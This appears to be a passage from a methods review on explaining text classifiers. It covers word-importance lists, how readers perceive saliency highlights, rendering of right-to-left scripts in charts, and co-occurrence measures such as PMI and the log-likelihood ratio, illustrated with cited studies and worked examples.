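The stable lists are much easier to recognise, with "recipe", "ingredients" and "preheat" for how-to pages and "bundesliga", "nba" and "reuters" for narrative. No word passed the filter for the spoken register. The classifiers could hardly identify that register (average F1 of 0.26), so an empty list seems the right result. The words from a simpler linear classifier were more stable, appearing in 92% of runs on average, compared with 74% for XLM-R, but its selection rule was looser, admitting 1,000 words per register in each run.

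Retraining on the same collection can't remove the collection's quirks. Four weekday names are among the top 15 words for opinion, probably because many of the texts are dated blog posts. A stable word can also have two opposite uses. If an analyst takes only the highest-scoring words from each text, B's 80 negative uses will rarely be among them. B's average will then be close to +0.3, and it will look consistently positive.

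### Sorting words by kind

Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, tried to make lists more useful to social scientists by moving subject-matter words to the top and everyday words to the bottom. They removed most references to parties and politicians from speeches by Sweden's two largest parties, the conservative Moderates and the Social Democrats, then trained a BERT classifier to tell which party each speech came from. The classifier got 78% of held-out speeches right, while two people who tried the task on 100 speeches got 58% and 56%.

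They then scored the words in another 2,000 speeches with LIME. From each speech that the model classified correctly, they took the top ten words and assigned each to a party by the sign of its score. A word like B therefore goes on both lists. After they dropped words that occurred in only one or two speeches, 1,456 words remained for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats.

They sorted these words in two ways. The first divides the sum of a word's LIME scores by its number of occurrences, so a common word that seldom makes a top ten ranks near the bottom. "Left-wing government" came first for the Moderates, and "as" and "one" were among the last. The second takes each word's vector from a separate model of general Swedish, finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, and sorts the words along it, without using the LIME scores. Political terms were at one end. The first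 word on this second list is unusually political, but the classifier may have relied on it less than on the 500th.

"The budget bill" came second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats on the second list. Saynova and colleagues think the parties mention it in different contexts, which a list of single words can't show. "Tax increases" came fifth for the Moderates and "tax cuts" fifth for the Social Democrats, although the Moderates are the party of lower taxes. Each party was probably attacking the other's policy, so anyone who read the lists as party programmes would attribute each tax policy to the wrong party. The method's last step helps by printing the 20 words on either side of each occurrence. Two printed passages containing "labour market policy", a term from the Social Democrats' list, call for more measures to help people into work, which fits the party, but they don't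 show how the party's other speakers use the term.

The political words may account for only a small part of what the model does. The top ten words leaned towards the political end in 211 of the 2,000 speeches. The classifier got 88% of those right, compared with 79% of the rest. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the classifier beat the human readers partly because it could detect small differences in how often speakers use common words. If so, the common words at the bottom of the list explain much of the model's success.

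Everyday words were even more prominent in Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*. Two psychiatrists labelled 966 posts from a Reddit forum about narcissism, and the researchers trained classifiers to find posts whose writers showed narcissistic traits or described other people who did. They applied LIME to a logistic regression that used word frequencies and sentiment scores. Words for everyday circumstances, such as "school", "working", "wife" and "friends", filled 53% to 79% of the top five places, depending on the experiment.

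Aladağ and colleagues give two reasons. One is a side effect of TF-IDF features, which are zero for almost every vocabulary word in any one post. The other is that the model relied on what forum members write about, since "wife" and "friends" had substantial positive weights. They can't tell how much each reason contributes. One person sorted the words into nine categories, so the shares are approximate. The words are also hard to sort without the sentences they came from. To take two invented posts, "wife" is part of a description of conflict in "My wife says I never apologise" but is background in "My wife and I moved house".

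They also removed obvious keywords, such as "narcissism" and "diagnose", and retrained the model. Its F1 score fell by only 3.6% on average, and the new top words included "aware", "hurt" and "think". As they point out, the change in the list is partly mechanical, because removing words from a top 20 always moves others up. The new list shows which words the retrained model uses, and the original model may have made little use of them. All the word lists also describe the weaker classifier, which had an F1 of 0.667 in the comparison within the forum. The best classifier, which used vectors from an OpenAI model, had 0.892 and may have relied on different information.

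An analyst can keep a little context by pooling scores within smaller groups. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains classifiers that detect machine-written text in dialogues. It pools scores separately for each dialogue act, which is what a speaker does with a remark, such as asking a question. The resulting lists did better on AOPC, the deletion test, than a single list per class, for every dataset, class and pooling rule compared. A list for questions better shows how the model treats a question, but it draws on fewer texts.

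### Changing the scores before anyone sees them

Aghababaei and colleagues clean up the scores within each text. Their main model, BERTAgent, rates how strongly a sentence expresses agency, the capacity to set goals and pursue them. The rating can be negative, as for a sentence about laziness.

They first compared integrated gradients with three alternatives on four datasets, two of tweets, one of film reviews and one of stories of harassment. Two fast methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, took about a tenth of the time but had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four. Sequential integrated gradients took at least ten times as long as the ordinary version and did better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens. They ran the sequential version with 50 steps instead of 300 on the longer texts, but the extra steps made almost no difference to these measures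 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Of the four baselines, the mask token did worst and a vector of zeros did best overall. But Bastings and colleagues had found zeros to be the worse choice for BERT. The best baseline apparently depends on the model and the test, so it makes sense to compare several before pooling thousands of scores.

In "not lazy", most of the positive score falls on "not", which would be of little use at the top of a list. Aghababaei and colleagues use a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links in a sentence, to join a negation to the word it negates, and they give the pair the sum of the two scores. The rule also covers longer forms such as "never been unmotivated". A reader can then see that "not lazy" counts as agency, and the total score stays the same. The rule depends on the parser, though, and would probably leave "far from lazy" as separate words. It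 also splits a word's count between its plain and negated forms. With a minimum frequency of five, four uses of "lazy" and two of "not lazy" would pass as one entry but not as two.

Their next step is riskier. If a sentence has a positive rating, they set its negative scores to zero, and if it has a negative rating, they set its positive scores to zero, because they worry that mixed signs would confuse readers. In one of their examples, "person" and "lazy" lose their negative scores because the sentence is rated positive. The display then shows which words support the rating, but not that any counted against it. They also rescale the colours so that a sentence with a weak rating looks pale, whether it contains little evidence of agency or strong evidence on both sides.

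Pooling would make this worse. If B's 80 negative uses all occur in sentences with positive ratings, their scores become zero, and B's signed mean rises from 0.06 to 0.18.

Aghababaei and colleagues checked the cleaned scores against 802 short texts that people had written to move others to act on a social issue. The writers and other readers had highlighted the passages they found most effective. The highlighted words' total agency score was more than 40% of the total for the same number of top-scoring words, and clearly higher than the total for randomly chosen words. This overlap between highlighted and high-scoring words is evidence of plausibility. However, because the researchers had already set the contrary scores to zero, words that lowered the rating couldn't reduce a highlighted passage's total.

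### A model that fits 336 stories perfectly

BERTAgent was trained on a large dataset, but most concepts in social psychology have no dataset that large. In a second experiment, Aghababaei and colleagues used 336 stories by women, some real and some invented, about being the target of verbal aggression. Each story had labels for details such as the aggressor's gender, the aggressor's relationship to the victim, and the level of fear or sexual objectification. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on all the stories, holding none back for testing, until it got every label right.

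Engineers call this overfitting and normally avoid it, because a model that has memorised its training texts does badly on new ones. The researchers did it deliberately because they wanted to describe these particular stories, so the model had to learn everything peculiar to them.

Many of the top words make sense. The list for male aggressors includes "boyfriend" and "brother", the list for acquaintances includes "boss" and "supervisor", and the list for high fear includes "violence", "scare" and "afraid". For a concept as hard to define as objectification, such lists are an easy way to find candidate words for a dictionary, which is one of the uses the researchers propose.

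Perfect accuracy is no evidence that the top words have anything to do with the labels, because a large network can get 336 labels right by identifying each story from any distinctive word in it. "Pizza" is among the top 20 words for both high fear and high objectification, and one or two stories could be enough to put it there. Only five stories have both male and female aggressors, and the list for that class includes "walk", "dog" and "house". A network of this size could also fit labels assigned at random, and integrated gradients would still produce a top 20 for every class.

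Shuffling the labels, retraining and comparing the lists would show how much of this is due to chance. Retraining many times and keeping the words that recur, as Rönnqvist and colleagues did, would also help. Without such checks, the sensible words convince readers mainly because readers expected them.

### When a list contradicts the word counts

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency program. They hid the names, replaced "he" and other male words with female ones, and trained three models to predict the applicant's gender. They averaged the SHAP scores for each word, dropped words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed to women, and "respectful",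 "military" and "humble" pointed to men.

These lists describe weak classifiers. The best of the three, a small version of BERT called DistilBERT, classified 63% of the letters correctly. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have been more accurate. The model had still learned something, because it recognised 74% of the letters about men and 40% of those about women. Guessing "male" at random 74% of the time would have recognised only 26% of the letters about women.

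To find out how much the listed words mattered, Alexander and colleagues masked them and retrained the models. DistilBERT's F1, averaged over the two genders, fell from 0.577 to 0.550. It fell to 0.563 when they instead masked words chosen by comparing word frequencies, without any model. Llama 2, a bigger language model, had the largest drop, from 0.561 to 0.408 with the SHAP words masked. A model that calls every letter male also scores exactly 0.408, so the retrained Llama 2 was probably no longer telling the letters apart. The size of its drop is therefore weak evidence of how much those particular words mattered.

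They also masked single words and counted how often DistilBERT's prediction changed. Masking "leadership" changed it from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times, so the word seems to push the model towards "male". But in their frequency comparison, "leadership" is more typical of women's letters, so it would be wrong to conclude that referees write about leadership more often for men. "Rotation" seems to push the model towards "female" but is more typical of men's letters. A model can weigh a word in the opposite direction to its frequency without being wrong, as with "problems" in the 300 invented reviews. The masking counts are small, though, and come only from letters that DistilBERT classified correctly before the masking and retraining and wrongly afterwards.

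Masking "liked" changed the model's prediction from female to male six times and almost never the other way, so the word pushes the model towards "female". The frequency comparison, however, groups the forms of a verb together and lists "like" among the words typical of men's letters. That single entry covers both "The nurses liked her" and "I would like to recommend her", which use the verb in quite different senses.

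## How people read highlighted words

A score can describe the model correctly and still mislead the person who sees it. Displays usually show scores as colour, with a stronger shade behind the words that matter more. How important a word seems also depends on its length, the words beside it and the reader's own idea of what should matter.

### The same shade on different words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 sentences from online reviews to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The shade of red behind each word indicated how important it was to a model that supposedly judged whether the sentence was positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

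The shades were random, and each participant saw different ones. No rating could be right or wrong about a real model, so the researchers looked at whether words with the same shade got different ratings. They fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each possible influence and allows for people who generally give high or low ratings. The F value in the table compares the strength of an effect with the noise in the data:

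| Influence | F | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shade of the word | 728.9 | Higher for stronger shades |
| Rank of its shade in the sentence | 4.4 | Lower if other words had stronger shades |
| Word length | 4.2 | Rose up to about eight characters, then fell |
| Repeated exposure | 2.1 | Rose as participants saw more sentences |
| Sentence length | 1.8 | Lower in long sentences |
| Sentiment of the word | 1.6 | Higher for strongly positive or negative words |

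All six effects were significant, but shade mattered far more than anything else. Readers are unlikely to mistake a white word for a dark red one just because it is long. Length and the other influences matter more when two words have similar shades.

Longer words probably seem more important because the coloured box behind them is bigger, though this doesn't explain why perceived importance falls after eight characters. The effect of rank isn't obviously a mistake, since importance is partly relative. The effect of sentiment is harder to defend, because it suggests that participants partly answered the easier question of how important the word was to their own judgement of the sentence.

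A German version with 25 people and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and repeated exposure, but not of rank. Words in capitals also got higher ratings. In a third study, 60 people saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier. Word length and rank affected their ratings, but sentence length and repeated exposure did not. Each participant saw only 50 sentences in the ordinary colour display this time, which made a gradual change in ratings harder to detect.

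### Neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and examined the words on either side of the rated one. They showed random shades to 64 people and SHAP scores from a real model to 36. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if the words formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

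When words were shaded at random, people's rating of a word's importance moved towards the shade of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase. A strong shade on "New", for example, makes "York" seem more important than its own shade suggests. This happened only when the rated word had a medium shade. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a strong shade on "since" in "New York since" makes "York" seem less important.

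With SHAP scores, the neighbour to the right of a phrase affected ratings instead. Ratings of pale words moved towards that neighbour's shade, and ratings of medium-shaded words moved away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this happens because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other.

The details of how neighbouring words affect ratings are uncertain. With random shades, the largest effect of a neighbour had an F of 1.5, against 581 for the word's own shade, and two of the three significant effects were close to the threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, which seems fair. The evidence for an effect of word length on ratings is firmer, since it appeared in all three earlier studies and in both parts of this one.

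In a phrase such as "not bad", each word's Shapley value already includes half of the interaction between the two words, and a reader may then combine the two scores again.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the study with 60 people. One uses the statistical model fitted to the English ratings to predict how far people will over- or underestimate each word's importance. A program then makes the word's shade weaker or stronger in small steps to compensate. For "Great people!", this removed 94.9% of the predicted distortion.

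In the test with people, the adjusted colours removed the effect of repeated exposure, but they replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. This may be partly because the correction came from ratings of random shades, while the test used integrated gradients.

The other remedy replaces the colours with a bar for each word. All the bars have the same width and a fixed top and bottom, so a long word no longer gets a bigger coloured area. This almost eliminated the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues also expected the fixed scale to stop people from comparing each word with the others in the sentence, but the effect of rank remained. Neither remedy helped with most of the other distortions.

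Bars are the better choice if readers need to compare long and short words, but the study found no display, including bars, that corrects a reader's opinion of which words should matter.

### When the drawing destroys the word

SHAP and LIME bar charts often have unreadable labels in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which run from right to left, even though the scores are correct. Zia and Malik traced the problem to Matplotlib, the plotting library that draws the labels. Until recently, Matplotlib put the letters in the wrong order. It also drew Urdu, Arabic and Persian letters separately, although most of them join up and change shape according to their position in the word.

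To measure the damage, Zia and Malik took 200 top words per language from classifiers of hateful or offensive posts. They drew each word as it would appear on a chart and had text-recognition software read it back. The character error rate is the number of letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to recover the word, divided by the word's length:

| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 3.10.8 with workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 with workaround |
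|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Many programmers use a workaround that rearranges the letters before Matplotlib draws them. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, puts the letters in the right order by itself, so it scrambles words that the workaround has already rearranged. An analyst who upgrades can get unreadable charts without any error message. The workaround never worked for Urdu because it relies on characters missing from the usual Urdu font.

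Zia and Malik's software, SHAP-RTL, has about the same error rates as the better column for each language, whichever version of Matplotlib is installed. Much of the remaining error in Urdu and Hebrew comes from the text-recognition software, which also makes mistakes on correctly drawn words. With SHAP-RTL, the bars still run from left to right.

No native readers took part, and the error rate may exaggerate the harm in some cases. "Problems" printed backwards as "smelborp" has an error rate of 1, but most English readers could work it out. Hebrew readers may also be able to work out reversed words, since Hebrew letters don't join. Reversed Urdu is probably harder to read, because its usual script joins the letters along a sloping line and the old charts separated the letters as well as reversing them.

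### Inventing reasons for a highlight

Readers usually assume that someone marked a passage for a purpose. A student, for example, may mark what is easy to forget, what sums up the text or what seems surprising. An attribution score only measures a word's effect on the model's output. Schuff and colleagues argue that readers still treat the model as if it reasoned like a person and fill in what the explanation leaves out.

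The participants' comments show this. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter. Another gave a surname the lowest rating and wrote of the model, "It probably didn't even notice the last name". The shades were random, so nothing about the surname explained its shade.

Readers who would have picked the same words as a model also can't assume that it draws the same conclusion from them. Venkatesh, Jaiswal and Nanda (2024), in *Comparing human text classification performance and explainability*, tracked the eye movements of 51 people as they sorted hospital accident reports into six causes of injury. They compared the words that people looked at most with LIME's top five words for a logistic regression. The overlap was largest for cuts, yet the model recognised 82% of the cuts, while the three groups of readers recognised between 59% and 76%.

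Some researchers have a language model write out the reasons instead of highlighting words. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared the two kinds of explanation for a detector of fake reviews. The 166 participants found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive. But the researchers had prompted the language model to mention cues that people in earlier interviews said they use themselves. Such an explanation could sound convincing whatever the detector had relied on, so the result is evidence that the written explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the detector.

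SHAP-RTL can also prompt a language model to explain the top words. In an Urdu example, the explanation describes how the surrounding words make a term offensive. But the study's classifiers were logistic regressions on single words and pairs of adjacent words. A word's weight in these models doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so the explanation may fit the comment but misdescribe how the classifier labeled it. Zia and Malik haven't tested whether these explanations are faithful to the classifier.

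### Catching the model's mistakes

Highlights could still be useful if they helped people notice when a model is wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested this with 480 people and 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Participants guessed what share of an earlier group had rated each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges such as 50% to 75%, and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

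The classifier had two parts, one that selected words and one that made a prediction from those words alone, so the highlights included every word that the second part used. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the classifier got wrong. It chose the right range for only 37.5% of the comments in the study, so participants had plenty of errors to catch.

| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
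|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.544 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Highlights saved time when participants also saw the prediction. Highlighting only the most toxic passage, or only words from a fixed list, made no significant difference either.

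When people saw highlights without a prediction, they called fewer harmless comments toxic but missed more toxic ones, probably because they paid less attention to the unhighlighted words. When they also saw predictions, highlights tended to make them more sceptical of "toxic" predictions and more willing to accept "not toxic" ones, which usually came with no highlights. A moderator who assumes that comments without highlights are safe will miss the same abuse as the classifier.

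Carton and colleagues suggest that the hard part was predicting how other people would react to the words, which highlights don't show. Another experiment fits this explanation. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people short texts that spelled out the social bias a comment implied. Machine-written texts improved judgements of hard toxic examples by 2.4%, and expert-written texts improved them by 7.2%.

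Highlights can also make errors more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the facts in a question and the places in their answer that used them. The model generates these marks as part of its answer, so they are not attribution scores. With the marks, people took an average of 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62 and were better at recognising correct answers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

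A summary of the whole model may be more useful than highlights in single texts. In an experiment from *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), people practised editing texts to lower a classifier's confidence with explanations, then did the same without them. When the classifier was BERT, word weights from a linear model trained to imitate it helped them, but highlights from popular local methods didn't. This result favours class-level word lists, though only for predicting how edits change the output.

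The most encouraging result comes from Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*. In 2019, they asked 4,302 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some saw a classifier's prediction, and some also saw a line naming the words behind it, such as "normal" and "clear". Three people judged each sentence under each condition, and their majority vote counted as the answer.

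The explanations helped with sentences that a control group without AI had got wrong. When the classifier was right about such a sentence, 88.9% of the votes were correct with explanations and 76.4% without. When the classifier was also wrong, 50% were correct with explanations and 25% without. The words named in the explanations sometimes revealed the error, as when the classifier treated "left" or "canal" as a sign of disease.

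These results need some caution because only 184 of the 1,048 votes concerned sentences that the control group got wrong. The comparison is also between different people, so it doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The abstract reports a larger benefit when the classifier was confident, but the regression results show a clear benefit at low confidence and almost none at high confidence.

An odd word is also an unreliable sign of error. "Problems" seems an odd reason to call a review positive, even when the prediction is correct. Genc and colleagues found no sign that explanations lowered accuracy overall, but their participants always saw the whole sentence and the ones before and after it. If the explanation for "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" had been the word "erosion", they could still have seen the "no".

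## Recovering context by counting neighbouring words

A reader who finds "problems" on the list for positive reviews can recover some of the word's context by counting the words that occur near it. If "no" and "without" appear beside "problems" far more often than by chance, that helps explain why the word is on the list. A co-occurrence cloud displays these counts for one chosen word, with its strongest neighbours in the largest type.

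The idea is much older than explainable AI. Linguists call words that habitually occur together collocations, and in the 1950s the British linguist J. R. Firth argued that a word's collocations are part of its meaning. Computers later made collocations easy to count. In 1990 Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks proposed pointwise mutual information as a tool for dictionary writers, and in 1993 Ted Dunning recommended the log-likelihood ratio because it works better for rare words. Both measures are still in common use.

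### Building a cloud

The analyst works through five steps:

1. Choose a word, usually one near the top of the list for a class.
2. Set a window, which is how close another word must be to count as a neighbour.
3. Count the neighbours separately in each class.
4. Compare each count with what chance would produce, using an association measure.
5. Draw the words, with a stronger association giving larger type.

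Linguists who study large text collections often choose which word to examine by keyword analysis, which looks for words that set one collection apart from another. *Predictive keywords* (Kyröläinen and Laippala, 2023) recasts this as a classification task. A linear classifier learns to tell the two collections apart, its accuracy measures how well it does so, and its weights supply the keywords. A classifier's top words are therefore closely related to the keywords whose neighbours linguists routinely look up.

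The size of the window determines which neighbouring words are counted. A window of one word on either side of "problems" catches the "no" in "no problems" but misses it in "no more problems". A window of a whole sentence catches both, but it also catches the "no" in "No manual, and problems from day one", which doesn't apply to "problems". Word pairs counted in narrow windows tend to be set phrases, while those counted in wide windows tend to reflect the topic. Some programs slide a window along the text one word at a time and count how many windows contain both words of a pair. With windows of 20 words, two adjacent words in the middle of a long text share 19 windows, and two words 15 places apart share only 5, so close pairs count for more.

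Filtering the neighbouring words before drawing the cloud can remove the most useful ones. *TACOMORE* (2024) has a language model do a linguist's analysis of COVID-19 research abstracts. The model receives the 100 strongest collocates of "china", keeps only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and uses them with their source passages to summarise how the abstracts link China to the disease. This filter is sensible for "china", but for "problems" it would remove "no" and "without", the two neighbours that explain the most.

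### Three measures, three different clouds

Suppose a collection of 10,000 review sentences has "problems" in 200 of them, "no" in 1,000 and both words in 90. If the words had nothing to do with each other, "no" would occur in a tenth of the sentences with "problems", which is 20. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the real number with the expected one:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ] = log₂ (observed / expected)

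Here p(a, b) is the share of sentences that contain both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares that contain each. For "no" and "problems", PMI is log₂(90/20) = 2.17. A PMI of zero means no association, a negative value means the words appear together less often than expected by chance, and each extra point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

Suppose the misspelling "chargr" occurs in two sentences, both of which contain "problems". We would expect 0.04 such sentences by chance, so PMI is log₂(2/0.04) = 5.64. This is the highest PMI any word can have with "problems" in this collection, and every word that occurs only in sentences containing "problems" has it, even if it occurs just once. A cloud that uses PMI for size would therefore fill up with typing errors and brand names.

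The log-likelihood ratio takes the amount of evidence into account:

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

The sum runs over four kinds of sentence: those with both words, those with only the first, those with only the second and those with neither. O is the observed number of each kind, and E is the number expected if the words were unrelated. For "no" and "problems", the observed numbers are 90, 110, 910 and 8,890, and the expected numbers are 20, 180, 980 and 8,820, so G² is 168.1. For "chargr", G² is 15.7.

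Adding a very common word completes the comparison:

| Neighbour | Sentences with it | Of these, with "problems" | Expected | PMI | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 6,000 | 125 | 120 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 2.17 | 168.1 |
| "chargr" | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 5.64 | 15.7 |

The biggest word in the cloud is "the" with raw counts, "chargr" with PMI, and "no" with G².

G² has no sign, so it is also large for words that occur together less often than chance predicts. If "excellent" occurs in 1,000 sentences and only two of them contain "problems", G² is 28.9, and a program that ignores this will draw "excellent" larger than "chargr" as a neighbour of "problems". Doubling the number of sentences in the same proportions also doubles G² but leaves PMI unchanged, so G² values from a large class can't be compared with those from a small one. One reasonable compromise is to use G² and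 a minimum count to choose the words in the cloud, and PMI to set their size.

### One cloud for each class

Suppose that half of the 10,000 sentences come from positive reviews and half from negative ones, and that the counts divide like this:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| With "problems" | 110 | 90 |
| With "no" | 400 | 600 |
| With both | 75 | 15 |
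| Expected with both | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| PMI | 3.09 | 0.47 |

"No" would be one of the largest words in the positive cloud and hardly visible in the negative one. A single cloud for the whole collection would hide this difference, because "no" would have an unremarkable score of 2.17. "No" is also more common in negative reviews overall, so a list of typical words for each class would probably put it on the negative side. Only the count of words around "problems" shows how positive reviews use it.

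Drawing the cloud then loses some of this information. Doubling the height of a word's type makes it cover about four times the area, and a long word takes up more room than a short one with the same score. Most programs also put words wherever they fit, so "no" may appear next to "more" by accident. A plain table of the 20 strongest neighbours with their counts is less fun to look at, but it takes no more space and is easier to check.

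### Clouds of the top words themselves

Many published word clouds look like co-occurrence clouds but show a class's top words, or just its common words, without their neighbours. Font size also represents different quantities in different papers.

In *Text-based predictions of COVID-19 diagnosis from self-reported chemosensory descriptions*, for example, a model predicts COVID-19 from people's descriptions of changes in smell and taste. The paper's word cloud sizes words by frequency, and the large ones include "smell", "taste", "cannot" and "not". The correlation between a word's frequency and its SHAP importance was below 0.11, so readers can infer almost nothing from a word's size about how much it mattered to the model. *Use of 4 Open-Ended Text Responses to Help Identify People at Risk*, a study of gaming disorder, sizes words by importance instead. The researchers deleted each word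 in turn from the answers, measured how much the model's performance changed and sized the word by that change.

A cloud can show both quantities if it encodes them separately. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which explains models that answer questions about videos, uses size for a word's frequency and colour for its Shapley value, with blue for positive and red for negative. However, none of these displays would explain "problems", because they all show the word without its context. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* has the same limitation when it counts the tokens that appear in the top 50 for more than one class. Such a token may be used differently in each class, and counting its neighbours separately for each class would help show the difference.

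Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, drew word clouds for ten types of cancer from paragraphs of research papers. They compared clouds of words with high TF-IDF values, clouds that multiplied those values by a linear classifier's weights, and clouds of words that occur in a larger share of one class's texts than of the others'. "Patients" was prominent in the TF-IDF cloud for lung cancer, although it doesn't help distinguish one cancer from another. It still ranked fairly high with the classifier's weights, because its large TF-IDF value made up for its small positive weight.

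To keep some context, Horn and colleagues joined word pairs that belong together, such as "Larry Page" or "Memphis Grizzlies", where "Grizzlies" refers to a basketball team, not bears. They joined a pair if the number of times it occurs, divided by the count of its more common word, was above 0.1. In texts with the words shuffled, 99.99% of pairs fell below that threshold, so the rule rarely joins words by chance.

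Counting neighbouring words works well for names but badly for negation. In the invented collection, "no" occurs in 1,000 sentences, 90 of which also contain "problems". Even if the two words were adjacent every time, the score would be only 90/1,000 = 0.09, too low to join them as "no problems", although "no" accompanies 45% of the uses of "problems". Common words like "no" score low because they appear with so many other words.

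*FIND* (2020) gets closer to showing context that the model itself uses. It explains convolutional networks, which scan a text in short runs of adjacent words and keep the run that each internal feature responds to most strongly. *FIND* draws a cloud of these runs for each feature. If "no more problems" appears in a cloud, the feature responded to that run, which a count of neighbouring words can't establish. The method relies on this network design, so other types of model need another way of finding the runs.

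### Reddit posts about minority stress

Chapagain, Cascalheira and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing minority stress detection with transformers*, used both word clouds and a co-occurrence graph. Minority stress is the strain that members of stigmatised groups experience from prejudice, expecting rejection and hiding who they are. The researchers trained classifiers to detect it in posts from LGBTQ+ forums on Reddit, and made the word clouds from a collection of 5,789 hand-labelled posts.

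The word cloud for posts with minority stress includes "feel", "guy", "feeling", "friend", "men" and "gender". The cloud for the other posts includes "thank", "friend", "girl", "guy" and "men". "Feel" and "thank" suggest that the first class is more confessional and the second more conversational. But "friend", "guy" and "men" are prominent in both clouds, so only the way people use them could distinguish the classes. Counting the words near "friend" in each class might show whether the stressed writers mention friends as support or as people they are afraid to tell.

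The clouds come from the posts and their labels, and they would look the same if nobody had trained a model. Chapagain and colleagues therefore claim too much when they present the clouds as part of an effort to open the "black box" of their models.

The graph covers ten posts and the five most important words of each. Lines join each post to its words, weighted by TF-IDF, and also join pairs of words with a positive PMI. "Think", "feel" and "guy" form one group, which the researchers interpret as introspection, and "trans", "lesbian" and "people" form another, about identity. "Life" and "girl" connect the two. Unlike a word cloud, the graph shows links among the neighbouring words. *Architectures of Meaning, A Systematic Corpus Analysis of NLP Systems* (2021) uses the same kind of display to trace which designs of language-processing systems occur together in research papers.

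Ten posts is a small sample, though. One long post can create a whole group of words, and another ten posts might produce different groups. If the PMI values also come from just these posts, most pairs will occur together only once or twice, and PMI is least reliable for such pairs.

Some of the models take a graph of this kind as input, so the graph does give some information about them. Their final prediction is a weighted average of a transformer's output and the output of a network that passes information along the graph's lines. BERT performed best when the graph network had a weight of 0.2. Chapagain and colleagues report a significant improvement from adding the graph to RoBERTa, but the size of the benefit is hard to judge because their tables give an F1 of 0.854 with the graph and 0.856 without it. Even for these models, a picture of the graph doesn't show which lines affected the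 prediction for a particular post.

### Two lists that neighbours could clear up

*XAI in Computational Linguistics* doesn't go beyond its lists of words from the Slovenian parliament. It names "unity" as one of the concepts that left-leaning members use. *Združeni* ("united") was one of the words that pushed SloBERTa, a Slovenian language model, furthest towards "leftist", with a Shapley value of −24.07 in one speech.

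The paper also includes a linear classifier trained on words and phrases of up to three words. Its list for the left contains *združen levica*, the dictionary form of the party name United Left. *Združeni* may therefore be part of that name rather than an expression of belief in unity. The top word for the right, *Novi* ("new", +30.00), could likewise come from the party Nova Slovenija ("New Slovenia"), whose full name also appears in the classifier's lists. Counting the words that follow *Združeni* and *Novi* would take a few minutes and show whether they come from these party names.

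The phrases also improved the linear classifier, which got 86.6% of speeches right with single words alone, 90.3% with pairs added and 91.3% with groups of three as well.

Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, went back from the list to the texts, at least for a few words. They collected 23,801 Reddit comments that American football fans wrote during games, and trained a model to estimate from a comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment. LIME associated "announcers" and "commentators" with winning, an initially puzzling result that the researchers explain by saying that fans become defensive about criticism when their team is doing well. They quote a fan who objects to announcers mocking a player in the middle of a good game.

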